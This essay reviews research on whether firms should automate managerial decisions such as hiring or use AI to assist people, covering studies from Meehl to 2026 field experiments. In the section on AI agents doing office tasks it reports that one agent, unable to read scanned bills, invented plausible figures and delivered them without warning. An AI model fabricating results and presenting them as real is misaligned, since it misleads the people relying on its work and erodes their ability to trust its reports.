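# Automation and augmentation in management: when AI should decide and when it should assist

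## What automation and augmentation mean in a manager's decision

Management researchers use the terms "automation" and "augmentation" for two ways a firm can use artificial intelligence (AI). In automation, a machine takes over a task that a person used to do, while in augmentation, a person and a machine do the task together. The terms apply to any kind of work, but most of the debate concerns decisions that managers have long made themselves, such as whom to hire, which loan to approve or which product to develop. A firm that buys a decision tool (software that scores, recommends or chooses options) has to settle how much of the decision the tool will make.

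Raisch and Krakowski (2021), in *Artificial Intelligence and Management*, distinguish automation from augmentation. In automation, people hand a task to a machine and have little or no further part in it. In augmentation, they keep working closely with the machine, so that their intuition and common sense can make up for what it lacks, and a person's judgement still shapes the result in each individual case. Even in automation, somebody chose the goal, bought the software and can switch it off, so this involvement alone does not amount to augmentation. A firm may keep a human in the loop, meaning that a person must approve the machine's output or can change it before it takes effect. If that person approves everything unread, the decision is in effect automated.

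### Rules, learned models and agents

Raisch and Krakowski count two different kinds of software as AI. The first is rule-based software, in which programmers write conditions and consequences, such as paying an expense claim if it has a receipt and falls under the limit. The program stays as they wrote it, and the firm knows in advance how it will handle every case the rules cover. This works for invoices and expense claims but fails for most managerial tasks, because nobody can state the rules for them in full. For example, an experienced recruiter may recognise a good candidate without being able to explain how.

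Machine learning avoids the difficulty by deriving the rule from examples. In supervised learning, managers supply past cases with their outcomes, such as current employees' application files and later performance ratings, and the machine builds a model that links the two. In unsupervised learning, it looks for patterns in unlabelled data. The firm no longer has to state the rule, but it takes on new risks. A model can overfit, capturing random errors in its training data along with the real regularities, and then do badly on new cases. It can also pick up correlations that are accidental or that no employer should act on. For this reason, Raisch and Krakowski want people who know the work to review what the machine has learned. They also point out that a model trained on data about past bankers contains nothing about the data-science skills that future bankers will need.

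An AI agent carries out a series of actions towards a goal without approval of each step, whereas a scoring model only returns a number. Wu, Ziems and colleagues (2026), in *When Does AI Augment Work?*, a white paper from a workshop of researchers, firms and regulators, therefore ask organisations to record what an agent may generate, recommend, decide or execute, and where people review, authorise or override it (replace its recommendation with another choice). In their worked example, researchers define the purpose of a survey and write the opening questions. An AI interviewer then rephrases those questions, chooses follow-ups within approved bounds and does a first sort of the answers. No researcher approves each follow-up, yet each one affects the evidence that the researchers will later interpret. Wu and colleagues conclude that a final sign-off gives little assurance when the person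 signing cannot assess how the evidence was produced. The same would hold for an agent that interviews job candidates.

### The steps of one hiring decision

A decision involves several kinds of work, and a firm can handle each differently. Herbert Simon, the economist and AI pioneer, divided decision-making in 1960 into intelligence (finding the occasion for a decision), design (working out possible courses of action) and choice. In *A Framework for Management Information Systems*, Gorry and Morton (1971) used these phases to consider which parts of a decision a computer could handle. If a firm can specify rules for all three phases, the computer can do everything. In simple stock control, for example, it can detect that stock has fallen below a set point, calculate the quantity with a formula and place the order. If only finding the problem is hard, they suggested that the manager and the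 computer look for it together and that the computer do the rest.

Hiring breaks down in the same way, and at each step the firm has a choice.

| Step | Automated | Augmented |
|---|---|---|
| Set the criteria | Software derives predictors of job performance from staff records, and the firm uses them as they stand | HR managers examine the predictors and strike out the biased or accidental ones |
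| Gather information | Software collects applications and runs a standard online test | A recruiter holds the interview and draws on questions that a tool suggests |
| Assess candidates | A model scores every applicant | A recruiter rates each applicant with the model's score in view |
| Choose | The highest scores receive offers | A manager picks from a shortlist that the model produced |
| Check the outcome | Software compares scores with later performance and adjusts the model | Managers and analysts use the software to study which hires went wrong, then revise the criteria |

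In practice, firms combine automation and augmentation. At the bank JP Morgan Chase, according to Raisch and Krakowski, experienced HR managers spent a year working with an AI system to find reliable predictors of job performance and remove those that were statistically biased or socially objectionable. The bank then automated the assessment of candidates on the resulting criteria. HR managers still make the selection, because there are no codified data on factors such as cultural fit. Unilever, the consumer-goods company, also automated the first assessment and augmented the final selection. Unilever reported that hiring time fell from four months to two weeks, that it saved £1 million a year, and that the ethnic and gender diversity of new hires rose by 16%. None of these figures measures how well the new hires did their jobs, which the last step in the table would have to establish.

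The split also matters because a manager can make the final choice and still judge only a few of the applicants. If 1,000 people apply and the model passes ten of them to a manager, the manager chooses among those ten, but the decision to reject the other 990 was automated.

A single step can be automated to different degrees. Parasuraman, Sheridan and Wickens (2000), in *A model for types and levels of human interaction with automation*, offer a framework for deciding which functions of a system to automate and how far. They distinguish four types of function (acquiring information, analysing it, selecting a decision and carrying it out), and each can have its own level of automation. For selecting a decision, they use a ten-point scale based on earlier work by Sheridan and William Verplank. At the first level, the computer gives no help. Over the next three, it goes from listing the options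 to narrowing them to a few to suggesting one. At the fifth level, it carries out its suggestion if a person approves, and at the sixth it does so unless a person vetoes it within a set time. From the seventh level on, it acts without waiting for approval or a veto, and the levels differ in whether it informs anyone afterwards. At the tenth, it acts with no human involvement.

Firms can most easily misjudge what they have bought when a tool falls in the middle of the scale. At the fifth level, a tool that drafts rejection letters sends each one only when a recruiter clicks to approve it. At the sixth, it sends each letter after 24 hours unless the recruiter stops it. Both arrangements keep a human in the loop, but if the recruiter is ill for a week, candidates are left waiting at the fifth level and rejected at the sixth. Augmentation in Raisch and Krakowski's sense probably ends around here,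 because from the seventh level no person exercises judgement before the system acts.

Parasuraman and colleagues add that automation changes people's work as well as replacing some of it. A recruiter who once read applications and now watches a queue of pending rejections has a different job and may need different skills. Critics of the scale object that it treats every increase in automation as a loss of human control. Sheridan himself remarked in 2000 that readers had taken the levels more seriously than anyone expected.

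### Three meanings of "augmentation"

People who disagree about augmentation often mean different things by the word. Raisch and Krakowski use it to mean humans and machines working on a task together, whether or not the work turns out well.

An older usage defines augmentation by its result. Douglas Engelbart, an engineer at the Stanford Research Institute, wanted to build computer aids for people with hard problems, including executives. In *Augmenting Human Intellect* (1962), he defined augmentation as an increase in a person's capability, meaning faster or better understanding, faster or better solutions, and solutions to problems that had seemed insoluble. His example was an architect who tries out a building on a screen while the computer calculates effects such as the glare one window will throw onto the road on midsummer mornings. By this standard, the person only has to do better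 with the computer than without it. Synergy is a harder standard, which requires the pair to outperform whichever of the two is better alone. Wu and colleagues go further and reserve "genuine" augmentation for workflows that still show gains after counting all the time people spend on checking and repair, and that also preserve human control, clear accountability, learning, careers and a sense of purpose. Much of what other writers call augmentation would not meet that definition.

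In the third meaning, which concerns the labour market, a technology augments labour if it raises the demand for it. Simon gave an early account of how this can happen, which Langlois (2002) revived in *Cognitive Comparative Advantage and the Organization of Work*. Suppose that computers are a thousand times faster than bookkeepers at arithmetic but only a hundred times faster than stenographers at taking dictation. An hour of computer time then replaces a thousand hours of bookkeeping or a hundred hours of stenography. As long as computer time is scarce, firms will use it for bookkeeping, so Simon expected the share of bookkeepers among employees to fall and the share of stenographers to rise. The stenographers benefit from the computers even though they don't use them and are slower than them at taking dictation.

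A single tool can meet one of these definitions and fail another. For example, a recruiter might read each application with a model's score beside it. Suppose that 60 of every 100 people the recruiter hires unaided turn out well, compared with 66 when the recruiter uses the tool and 70 when the tool decides alone (these figures are invented). This is augmentation as joint work, and it improves on the person alone, but it is not synergy because the tool does better by itself. If the tool also halves the reading time and the firm hires no more people than before, the firm needs fewer recruiters, so the tool does the opposite of augmenting in the labour-market sense. If instead the scores are poor and the recruiter trusts them too much, so that only 57 hires turn out well, the work is still joint but the result is worse than with no tool. A firm that automates screening completely, on the other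 hand, may find recruitment so cheap that it opens more posts and takes on more interviewers.

### From Simon and Newell to Zuboff

The idea that computers might take over management is nearly as old as AI research. In November 1957, Herbert Simon gave a lecture he had written with Allen Newell, later published as *Heuristic Problem Solving* (Simon and Newell, 1958). They called a problem well-structured if people can state it in numbers and solve it by a known method of computation. They conceded that most executive decisions don't fit this definition. An executive drafting a sick-leave policy, for example, works with words rather than numbers. But they held that computers had begun to solve ill-structured problems too, using heuristics, which are rules of thumb that guide a search without guaranteeing an answer. They predicted that within ten years a computer would be world chess champion,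 prove an important new theorem and compose music that critics valued, and that most theories in psychology would take the form of programs.

Conversable Economist's *1957 when machines that think learn and create arrived* (2020), a blog post that reprints long passages of the lecture, notes that a computer first beat the reigning chess champion in a match in 1997, thirty years after Simon's deadline. Simon still called his predictions a success in an email exchange, Rapaport and Simon's *citation needed for your prediction about chess* (1998), and wrote that he would make them again.

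Langlois recounts that in 1960 Simon expected machines to be technically capable of every human function in organisations well within 25 years. Simon did not conclude that firms would use machines for everything, because they would divide work between people and machines according to comparative advantage. *What have computers to do with management?*, a 1959 RAND Corporation paper, similarly argued that once programmers solve the technical problems, the choice between person and computer depends less on feasibility than on economic and other consequences.

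Gorry and Morton found in 1971 that computers had hardly affected the decisions that occupied senior managers. Nearly all the effort had gone into structured, operational matters. They expected more decisions to become structured as people came to understand them. Reordering stock, for example, had once been skilled work for a well-paid middle manager, but by 1971 a formula did it better on average for standard items. Gorry and Morton still expected managers to have plenty left to do.

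In 1988 the social scientist Shoshana Zuboff published *In the Age of the Smart Machine*, which drew on several years of research in offices and factories that had recently moved to computers. According to her website, she argues that information technology can automate an operation and at the same time "informate" it, turning it into information that people can examine. For example, a system that screens job applications also leaves a record of which criterion excluded whom, and managers can learn from that record if the firm lets them. The Christian Science Monitor's review of the book, *Computer transformations in the world of workers*, reports that many white-collar workers in the workplaces she studied found their jobs more mechanical, with less room for judgement, while others found theirs more interesting and understood their companies better.

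Management research largely lost interest in AI because progress after the 1950s was slow. Raisch and Krakowski describe how scholars settled on a division in which machines would handle routine operations and people would keep the complex work of management. Management scholars studied the people and left the machines to computer scientists and operations researchers. This division lasted while software needed explicit rules. It ended when machine learning let firms apply models to hiring or product development without anyone writing down the rules.

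There are four main views on what a firm should do with that ability. Some argue that it should keep people in the decision because managers bring context and judgement that the data lack. Others would let the machine decide. They argue that a good model is more accurate and consistent than a manager, and that a manager who can override it will often make the result worse. A more empirical group would have the firm test the person, the machine and the pair, and give each decision to whichever does best. Raisch and Krakowski doubt that a firm can make the choice once and for all, because they think automation and augmentation each lead to the other over time. Much of the disagreement is about whether a person and an AI together do better than the better of the two alone, whether human reviewers catch a machine's errors, and what a firm loses when its people stop deciding.

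## The case for keeping people in the decision

Raisch and Krakowski reviewed three widely read business books and report that all three advise managers to choose augmentation over automation. The books are *The Second Machine Age* (2014) by Erik Brynjolfsson and Andrew McAfee of MIT, *Only Humans Need Apply* (2016) by Thomas Davenport and Julia Kirby, and *Human + Machine* (2018) by Paul Daugherty and James Wilson of the consulting firm Accenture. Davenport and Kirby call augmentation "the only path to sustainable competitive advantage".

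The authors accept that firms can automate routine, well-structured tasks, but they advise keeping people involved in complex and ambiguous ones, which include most managerial decisions. They argue that people and machines have complementary strengths in these tasks. For example, a model can compare an application with thousands of past ones and apply the same criteria to all of them, while a recruiter can see that a two-year gap in a CV was military service. If each catches what the other misses, the pair should choose better than either alone. They can also learn from each other, because managers correct the model when it picks up an accidental pattern, and managers can use the model to find patterns they hadn't noticed.

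The claim that keeping people in the decision gives a firm a competitive advantage rests on what its staff learn from working with the software. A bank's rivals can buy the same scoring software and soon match whatever it saves by automating, but they can't buy that learning. Daugherty and Wilson expect firms focused on automation to see some improvement, but expect that it "will eventually stall".

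That is a forecast, and JP Morgan Chase's hiring system shows a gap in the reasoning behind it. The bank's HR managers gained the kind of knowledge a rival can't buy while they developed the system's predictors. But once the bank had automated the assessment, it could keep that benefit without having the managers assess each candidate.

### What assistance did for customer-support agents

The best field evidence for mutual learning comes from a customer-support operation. *Generative AI at Work* (Brynjolfsson, Li and Raymond, 2023; published in the Quarterly Journal of Economics in 2025) followed 5,172 support workers at a large American business-software company. Most of them worked in the Philippines and answered technical questions from small firms by chat. The company introduced an assistant built on an early GPT model, mainly in the autumn and winter of 2020–21. The assistant suggested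 replies and linked to technical documents, and workers could use, edit or ignore what it offered.

The company could train only a few agents at a time, so colleagues on the same team got the tool in different months. This allowed the researchers to estimate its effect with the equation

y_it = δ_t + α_i + βAI_it + γX_it + ε_it

y is the number of problems agent i resolves per hour in month t, and AI is 1 if the agent has the tool and 0 otherwise. β is the change in y that came with the tool. The other terms allow for whatever affected everyone that month (δ), the agent's usual level (α), length of service (X) and chance (ε). The agent's usual level matters because managers did not choose at random who got the tool. Agents who later got it were already resolving 2.0 problems an hour, against 1.7 for those who never did.

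The tool raised resolutions per hour by 15% on average and by about 30% among less skilled and less experienced agents. Agents with two months on the job who used the tool did as well as agents with more than six months who didn't. Fewer of the newer agents quit, and customers became more polite. The most skilled agents gained little speed, and the quality of their conversations fell slightly.

The agents and the model learned from each other, as the business books would predict. The developers had trained the model on past conversations and marked which ones came from top performers, so it could pass on their habits to weaker colleagues. Agents retained some of what they learned. When the software failed, those who had used it still did better than before they had it, especially if they had followed its advice closely. But the top agents also began to follow the suggestions more, even though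 this made their conversations slightly worse. Brynjolfsson and colleagues point out that if the best agents contribute fewer original answers, later versions of the model will have less to learn from.

The study compares agents who had the tool with agents who didn't. The software never answered customers alone, so the 15% is a gain over the person alone, and the study doesn't show whether the pair would also beat the software alone. This hardly mattered in 2020, because the company couldn't realistically have let that system run unsupervised. A firm with a current model could, and it would need to test that option. The researchers expect that firms may develop systems that replace the agents, and they cite a meta-analysis of more than 100 experiments in which people working with AI did worse, on average, than the better of the two alone.

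### Bargaining power and jobs

Even if the software could answer the customers alone, there would still be a case against using it that way, based on who receives the gains. In *The Turing Trap*, Brynjolfsson (2022) argues that researchers and firms put too much effort into machines that imitate people, the goal implied by Alan Turing's 1950 test of whether a machine's answers could pass for a human's. Employers still need workers when AI lets them do things they couldn't do before, so those workers can insist on a share of what they help to create. If AI instead does the work they already do, employers can manage without them, so their pay tends to fall and more of the income goes to whoever owns the technology.

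This argument centers on who owns knowledge. An experienced loan officer may know which local businesses repay their debts in a bad year. The bank can't use that knowledge without her, so it has to pay her well and listen when she objects to a policy. Once a model has learned from her past decisions, the bank owns a version of what she knows and can use it in every branch. More generally, economists who study incomplete contracts have shown that bargaining power goes to whoever controls an asset the other side can't do without. Brynjolfsson's "trap" is the political result of workers losing that power. A government could tax the owners and share out the gains, but people whose work nobody needs would be in a weak position to insist on it.

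Brynjolfsson also thinks that automation creates less value than augmentation in the long run. If the mythical inventor Daedalus had automated all the work of ancient Greece, the Greeks would have had plenty of leisure and cheap clay pots, but no modern medicine. A bookshop that replaced its cashiers with robots would have saved a little money, whereas Amazon offered a far larger selection, reviews and round-the-clock shopping. He argues that firms automate anyway because swapping a machine into an existing task is easy, the saving is easy to measure, and the US tax code favours it. In 2021 the top federal rate was 37% on income from work and 20% on long-term capital gains.

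Much of this argument concerns society's interest, which can differ from the firm's. A firm that replaces its loan officers keeps the savings, while the officers' families and towns bear much of the loss, so Brynjolfsson wants governments to change the incentives. He also notes that a firm may have to spend nine dollars on skills and other intangible human capital for every dollar it spends on machine learning, and that the people it trains can take those skills to a competitor. This weakens Davenport and Kirby's claim that rivals can't acquire the advantage. The Amazon example doesn't support keeping a manager in each decision either, since Amazon's software recommends books without an employee approving each one.

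Employment data give some support to the distinction between replacing and assisting workers. *Canaries in the Coal Mine?* (Brynjolfsson, Chandar and Chen, 2026) uses American payroll records covering 3.5 to 5 million employees a month, up to June 2026, and finds no widespread loss of jobs to AI. But among workers aged 22 to 25, employment fell by about 11% after November 2022 in the two-fifths of occupations most exposed to AI, and rose by about 10% in the rest. The exposed group is 19% smaller than if it had kept pace with the others (0.89 divided by 1.10 is 0.81). Older workers show no comparable gap. The gap arose mostly because firms hired fewer young people, since exposed young workers did not leave or lose their jobs at a higher rate than others.

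To separate automation from assistance, the researchers used data from Anthropic, which makes the AI model Claude. Anthropic classifies requests by whether users hand a task over (automating use) or work on it with the model (complementary use). The researchers compared employment growth across occupations, accounting for both kinds of use and overall use together. In occupations one standard deviation higher on automating use, employment of 22-to-25-year-olds grew about 10 percentage points less, or 8 points less with more recent usage data. Complementary use had no clear association with young people's employment, but it was associated with about 2.4 points higher growth for workers aged 41 to 49.

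Brynjolfsson and colleagues do not present these figures as effects of AI. Employment trends in exposed occupations already differed before ChatGPT, particularly during the pandemic. These occupations also employ more graduates, and adjusting for this halves the gap between the most and least exposed fifths for young workers, from 18 points to 9. That adjustment may be too large, because AI may be best at the knowledge people acquire in formal education. Between 2022 and 2024, the gap was 13.2 points in the payroll records but only 2.2 points in a large national survey by the Census Bureau, which could be due to chance.

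The data also only partly fit the Turing Trap. If young workers had lost bargaining power, one might expect their pay to fall, but base pay has hardly diverged between exposed and other occupations. The data also compare occupations rather than firms, so they can't show whether a firm that automated did better or worse than a competitor that kept its people.

### Reflection about values

Another objection to automation would apply even if it made everyone richer. Lindebaum, Vesa and Den Hond (2020), in *Insights from "the machine stops" to better understand rational assumptions*, take their title from E. M. Forster's 1909 story about people who depend on a machine for everything. As Raisch and Krakowski summarise them, they distinguish formal rationality, which works by rules and calculation, from substantive rationality, the human capacity to reflect on values. They argue that automation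 brings formal rationality into an organisation, where it conflicts with substantive rationality, while augmentation preserves substantive rationality.

Suppose a bank's tool ranks loan applicants by how likely they are to repay. A flood ruins the shops in one town, and the tool correctly lowers the shop owners' scores because they have become worse risks. A loan officer might still ask whether a bank that has served the town for fifty years should help its customers through a bad year. She is questioning whether the likelihood of repayment should decide who gets a loan, and she would have to raise that question herself even if the tool were more accurate.

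Moser, den Hond and Lindebaum (2021) warn that the kind of calculation present-day computers perform, which they call "reckoning", may eventually replace judgement without people noticing. They argue that this could happen if managers come to believe that reckoning and judgement are the same, and that it could leave people's morality poorer. They think this shift is already happening.

This argument is more durable than arguments from accuracy because better software does little to weaken it. But it depends on people reflecting, and a loan officer with 200 scores to approve by evening probably won't. People can also apply their values before the tool runs, as the HR managers at JP Morgan Chase did when they removed socially objectionable predictors. However, whoever sets the criteria in January can't foresee a flood in June. The argument therefore supports having someone who can consider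 unusual cases and revise the criteria more strongly than it supports having someone approve every case.

### How employees react

The newest argument for augmentation is that automation fails because of its effect on the staff who remain. De Neve, Hancock and Niederhoffer (2026), in the Harvard Business Review article *Why Companies That Choose AI Augmentation Over Automation May Win*, describe a J-shaped curve in a firm's performance for each approach. Performance dips while the firm pays for new tools, training and redesigned jobs, then rises. Automation brings a short, shallow dip and early savings. The dip is longer and deeper with augmentation, but performance eventually rises higher because people find new uses for the technology.

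They think that employees' reactions will make the automation curve fall again, in six phases. Staff who suspect that AI will replace them use it only as much as they must. Layoffs then lower well-being and productivity. The smaller teams are overloaded and produce "workslop", the article's word for low-effort, low-quality AI-generated work. Employees begin to leave, often the best ones first, and the firm's reputation as an employer suffers. Finally, the firm runs short of future leaders because it has cut the junior jobs where they would have learned. Under augmentation, they expect the opposite at each step.

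In January 2026 the three researchers surveyed 1,294 full-time desk workers in the United States, Canada and the United Kingdom and asked why their organisation was adopting AI. About 62% thought the main aim was to augment employees, 34% thought it was to automate work and cut costs, and 4% were unsure. Those who thought the aim was to augment employees reported more engagement with AI and 32% lower intent to leave than those who thought it was to automate work. In related research, employees who felt forced to use AI reported producing workslop at a 65% higher rate than those who felt encouraged to use it.

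These figures describe employees' beliefs about their employer, and beliefs varied with rank. Among senior leaders, 81% thought their organisation was pursuing augmentation, compared with 53% of staff without managerial duties. The direction of causation is also uncertain, because someone who already dislikes an employer and plans to leave may be quicker to suspect its motives. De Neve and colleagues concede that AI adoption is too recent for long-run data on outcomes, so both curves are predictions. Niederhoffer works for the coaching company BetterUp, and two of the main examples, Block and Aon, are BetterUp customers, according to a disclosure in the article. Block laid off more than 4,000 people in February 2026, and Aon has promised to train its staff to work with AI.

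The argument also concerns layoffs more than decisions. A bank could let software decide every small loan and move the loan officers to work with larger clients, or it could keep a person in every decision and dismiss half the staff. Employees would have reason to fear for their jobs only in the second case. De Neve makes a broader case in the University of Oxford's *The firms racing to replace people with AI* (2026), complaining that firms put their productivity gains into "more of the same" and so automate the past. His complaint, like Brynjolfsson's story of Daedalus, is a reason to look for new products, which a firm can do whether or not managers approve each decision.

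### A comparison that includes AI working alone

To choose between augmentation and automation, a firm needs to know how the AI performs without a person. *How Do AI Agents Do Human Work?* (Wang, Shao and colleagues, 2025) compares AI agents with human workers on 16 office tasks in data analysis, engineering, computation, writing and design, such as checking attendance records or designing a company's web page. For each task, the researchers hired three qualified freelancers, who could use any tools they liked, and recorded their screens, mouse movements and keystrokes. They also gave every task to four AI agents: ChatGPT Agent, Manus, and two versions of the open-source agent OpenHands, one running on GPT-4o and the other on Claude Sonnet 4.

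Supporters of augmentation can point to two of the results. Compared with people who used no AI, those who used it for particular steps, such as asking ChatGPT for design ideas, worked 24.3% faster, while those who relied on it for the whole task worked 17.7% slower. Most people in the first group worked in much the same way as those without AI. Those who handed over the whole task spent their time reviewing and debugging what the AI had produced, which often took longer than doing the work by hand.

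This is thin evidence. About a quarter of the 48 freelancers used AI, and three-quarters of those used it for particular steps, so the comparison is between roughly nine people and three. They also chose how to use it. Wang and colleagues note that those who handed over whole tasks tended to have less expertise, so they might have been slower anyway.

There is also a problem of definition, because the researchers use "automation" to mean that a person delegates a task and then checks and repairs the result. This is closer to augmentation as Raisch and Krakowski define it, since the person's judgement still shapes the result. The slowdown therefore comes from supervising an unreliable machine. A firm that automated fully would avoid the slowdown but would have to accept the machine's errors.

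The agents' own runs show that full automation in 2025 would have saved time and money but led to more failures. On tasks that both completed successfully, agents took 88.3% less time than people. The freelancers charged $24.79 per task on average, while the two OpenHands agents cost $0.94 and $2.39. But the agents' success rates were 32.5% to 49.5% lower than people's, and some failures were hard to see. One agent could not read a set of scanned bills, so it invented plausible figures and delivered them in a spreadsheet with no warning, and a manager who received only the spreadsheet would have had little reason to doubt them.

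Whether delegating a task to an AI agent saves time for the same person depends on how often the agent's work needs repair. Suppose, using invented figures, that a task takes 60 minutes by hand, while handing it to an agent takes 5 minutes, checking the result takes 20, and repairing a bad result takes 70. If 65% of results need repair, delegation takes an average of 5 + 20 + 0.65 × 70 = 70.5 minutes, which is 17.5% longer than working by hand. If only 20% need repair, it takes 39 minutes, which is 35% less.

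The 17.7% slowdown, the gap in success rates and the 24.3% gain from using AI for single steps all came from the tools of 2025. Agents have improved a great deal since GPT-4o and Claude Sonnet 4, so none of these results is a safe guide for a firm choosing a system in December 2026. Checking a better agent's work would still take time, particularly if its remaining errors looked as plausible as the invented bills. But as errors become rarer, a firm has less reason to check every result, and the case for keeping a person in each decision has to rest more on values, jobs and trust than on the quality of the work.

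## The case for letting the machine decide

Psychologists compared experts with simple formulas decades before firms could buy decision tools, and the formulas usually did at least as well as the experts. Supporters of automation build on that record to argue that people should choose the goal and a model should make the individual decisions.

### Why experts lose to formulas

In 1954 the American psychologist Paul Meehl published a book about two ways of making predictions about people. In clinical prediction, an expert considers the facts and forms a judgement, while in statistical or "mechanical" prediction, a formula combines them the same way every time. *Clinical versus statistical prediction* (2005), a review of Meehl's work, credits him with making the choice between the two methods a central question in applied psychology. He concluded early on that the evidence strongly favoured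 the formulas.

Later reviews agreed. Grove and Meehl's *Comparative Efficiency of Informal (Subjective, Impressionistic) and Formal (Mechanical, Algorithmic) Prediction Procedures* (1996) drew on 136 studies from many fields and found that the formula almost always equalled or beat the expert. Grove and other colleagues published the full meta-analysis (a study that pools the results of earlier ones) in 2000. According to Pollock's *Notes on Meehl 1954 Clinical versus Statistical Prediction*, the expert did better in no more than 5% of the 136 studies. The other 95% include ties, which still favour the formula because it costs less than an expert.

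*Mechanical Versus Clinical Data Combination in Selection and Admissions Decisions* (Kuncel, Klieger and colleagues, 2013) compared formulas with expert judgement in hiring and university admissions, using 25 samples from 17 studies. Formulas predicted job performance more than 50% better than experts did, even when the experts knew the job and the organisation. With one partial exception, the experts had all the information the formulas used. Some of the formulas only added up an applicant's scores.

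Kuncel and colleagues explain the result with the "lens model", which compares how an expert uses a set of facts with how those facts relate to the outcome. Suppose a recruiter judges applicants on a test score, their experience and an interview. She gives most weight to experience for one applicant and to the interview for the next. She may have a good reason each time, but on average these departures from her usual weights make her predictions worse. Researchers have shown this by estimating an expert's usual weights from past judgements and applying them to every case, which consistently produces better predictions than the expert's own.

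The standard equation of the lens model separates the sources of error:

r = G × R_e × R_s + C × √(1 − R_e²) × √(1 − R_s²)

Here r is the correlation between the recruiter's predictions and the outcome, where 0 means no relationship and 1 a perfect one. R_e is the same correlation for the best formula. G measures how closely her usual weights match the formula's, and R_s measures how consistently she applies her usual weights. C measures how well her departures from those weights predict the part of the outcome that the formula misses.

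With invented values of 0.5 for R_e, 0.9 for G, 0.7 for R_s and zero for C, the recruiter's predictions correlate with the outcome at 0.9 × 0.5 × 0.7 = 0.315. If she applied her own weights consistently, the correlation would rise to 0.45, still below the formula's 0.5. To match the formula while remaining this inconsistent, she would need a C of about 0.3, but Kuncel and colleagues report that C is typically zero or very small.

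The same reasoning applies to a manager who adjusts the formula's score. An adjustment helps if it reflects something true that the formula missed, but otherwise it adds noise and makes the prediction worse.

### When managers overrule a hiring test

In *Discretion in Hiring*, Hoffman, Kahn and Li (2018) looked for this effect at 15 firms that had introduced a test for low-skilled service jobs. Applicants answered an online questionnaire about their skills, personality and likely behaviour at work, and an algorithm rated them green, yellow or red. The firms encouraged managers to consider the rating but generally let them hire whom they liked.

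In their 2015 working paper, Hoffman, Kahn and Li measured the quality of a hire mainly by how long the person stayed. Turnover was expensive for these firms because the median worker left after 99 days, several weeks of which were often spent in paid training. The firms introduced the test at different locations at different times, and workers hired with it stayed about 15% longer than those hired without it.

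The researchers then asked whether the managers improved on the test when they overruled it. Such an exception is hard to interpret, because the manager may know something or may just be biased. In their model, a manager values each applicant at

U = (1 − k)a + kb

where a is the applicant's value to the firm, b is anything else that appeals to the manager (such as having attended the same university), and k is the weight the manager puts on it. Managers with better private information make more exceptions, but so do managers with a higher k. A firm can tell which is the main cause by checking whether more exceptions go with better or worse hires.

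To compare managers fairly, Hoffman and colleagues counted every pair of applicants in which a manager hired the lower-rated one but not the higher-rated one. They divided the number of these exceptions by the largest number possible in that group of applicants. For example, suppose a manager has five green applicants and five lower-rated yellow ones, and hires two of each. Each yellow hire passes over three greens, which makes six exceptions. Hiring four yellows and no greens would have made 20, so the exception rate is 30%. The average applicant in the study was in a group with a rate of 24%.

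Higher exception rates were associated with worse hires. When the rate was one standard deviation higher (about 20 percentage points), hires stayed in the job for about 5% less time, even among groups with the same mix of ratings. Locations and managers that made more exceptions also gained much less from introducing the test. In the published version, Hoffman and colleagues conclude that managers often overrule the test because they are biased or mistaken, and "not only because they have superior private information".

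The evidence counts directly against the assumption that letting managers overrule a good test improves hiring, but it doesn't compare managers with a machine that hires alone. Even the managers who made few exceptions could interview applicants and choose among those the test rated green, and the researchers had to infer from their model what would happen if a firm removed that discretion.

### An AI interviewer, with people making the choice

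Kuncel and colleagues argued that people collect information well but make mistakes when they combine it. A firm might therefore keep its human interviewers and use a formula to choose whom to hire. Jabarian and Henkel (2026), in *Voice AI in Firms*, tested the reverse arrangement, in which AI conducted the job interviews and human recruiters made the hiring decisions.

Researchers studied about 70,000 applicants for real customer-service jobs in the Philippines, working with the recruitment firm PSG Global Solutions. They randomly assigned each eligible applicant to a human interviewer, an AI voice agent or a choice between the two. Applicants whom the AI interviewed were 12% more likely to receive an offer, and they were no less productive once hired. Job starts and one-month retention both rose by 18%, according to *From Matching Models to Recruiting Agents* (2026), a review of research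 on AI in recruitment.

An earlier version of the paper, Jabarian and Henkel (2025), gives the underlying rates, with a retention gain of 17%.

| Share of all applicants assigned to each interviewer | Human | AI | Relative gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| Received an offer | 8.70% | 9.73% | 12% |
| Started the job | 5.63% | 6.62% | 18% |
| Still employed after a month | 4.62% | 5.42% | 17% |

In both groups, about 82% of those who started were still there a month later (4.62 divided by 5.63, and 5.42 divided by 6.62), so the AI interviews did not produce hires who were more likely to stay. They led recruiters to find a larger number of acceptable people among the same applicants, which is valuable to a firm that always has vacancies.

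The AI covered a median of nine topics per interview, compared with five for the human recruiters, who more often ended interviews early. Jabarian and Henkel think the main advantage is consistency. When recruiters each interview in their own way, their differences add noise to what the firm learns about applicants. The AI asked everyone about the same topics while adapting its follow-up questions. This is close to Kuncel and colleagues' explanation of why formulas outperform human judgment, except that here the inconsistency arises while people collect the facts.

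The firm's recruiters did not expect this result. In a survey after the experiment, 61% expected the AI's interviews to be of lower quality, while 48% expected lower retention and 13% expected higher. Most respondents had already evaluated AI-led interviews. If recruiters misjudge a tool even after evaluating its output, a firm shouldn't rely on their impressions when deciding how much to automate.

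The experiment automated the gathering of information and left the choice with people, so it can't show that a machine would choose better. It also changed who assessed the applicants. Human interviewers scored their own interviews, whereas applicants interviewed by the AI were assessed by a recruiter who hadn't met them. Some of the gain may therefore come from separating the interviewer from the judge, which a firm could do without AI. Recruiters also gave the standardised language test more weight when the AI had done the interview, and so relied less on their impression of the interview.

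The AI interviews also had drawbacks. About 5% ended because the applicant didn't want to talk to a machine, and 7% had technical failures. Recruiters took about twice as long to review the AI's interviews as their own, according to eWeek's *AI-interviewed Applicants are 12% More Likely to Get an Offer*. Jabarian, who took an unpaid advisory post at PSG after the study, said in Chicago Booth's *Does AI Beat Humans at Recruiting?* that current voice AI probably suits high-volume, structured roles best.

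### Machine judgement in 2026

The formulas in Meehl's day could only combine facts that somebody had already turned into numbers. Many managerial decisions involve finding the relevant facts and weighing them without an established formula, so the old studies arguably don't cover them. Forecasting contests now provide some evidence on this kind of work. Questions in a recent Metaculus round included how many vehicles Tesla would deliver in a quarter and whether OpenAI would file to go public by a given date.

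*FutureEval Summer 2026 Results* (Wilson, 2026) compared a team of ten professional forecasters with a team of the ten best AI bots. The professionals led by 0.26 points per question, a statistical tie. If the two teams were equally good, chance alone would produce a gap at least that large about 94% of the time. In the second quarter of 2025, the professionals had led by 20 points. The Forecasting Research Institute's *AI models have likely reached parity with superforecasters on ForecastBench* reports a similar result on a separate benchmark, which compares AI models with people who have exceptional forecasting records.

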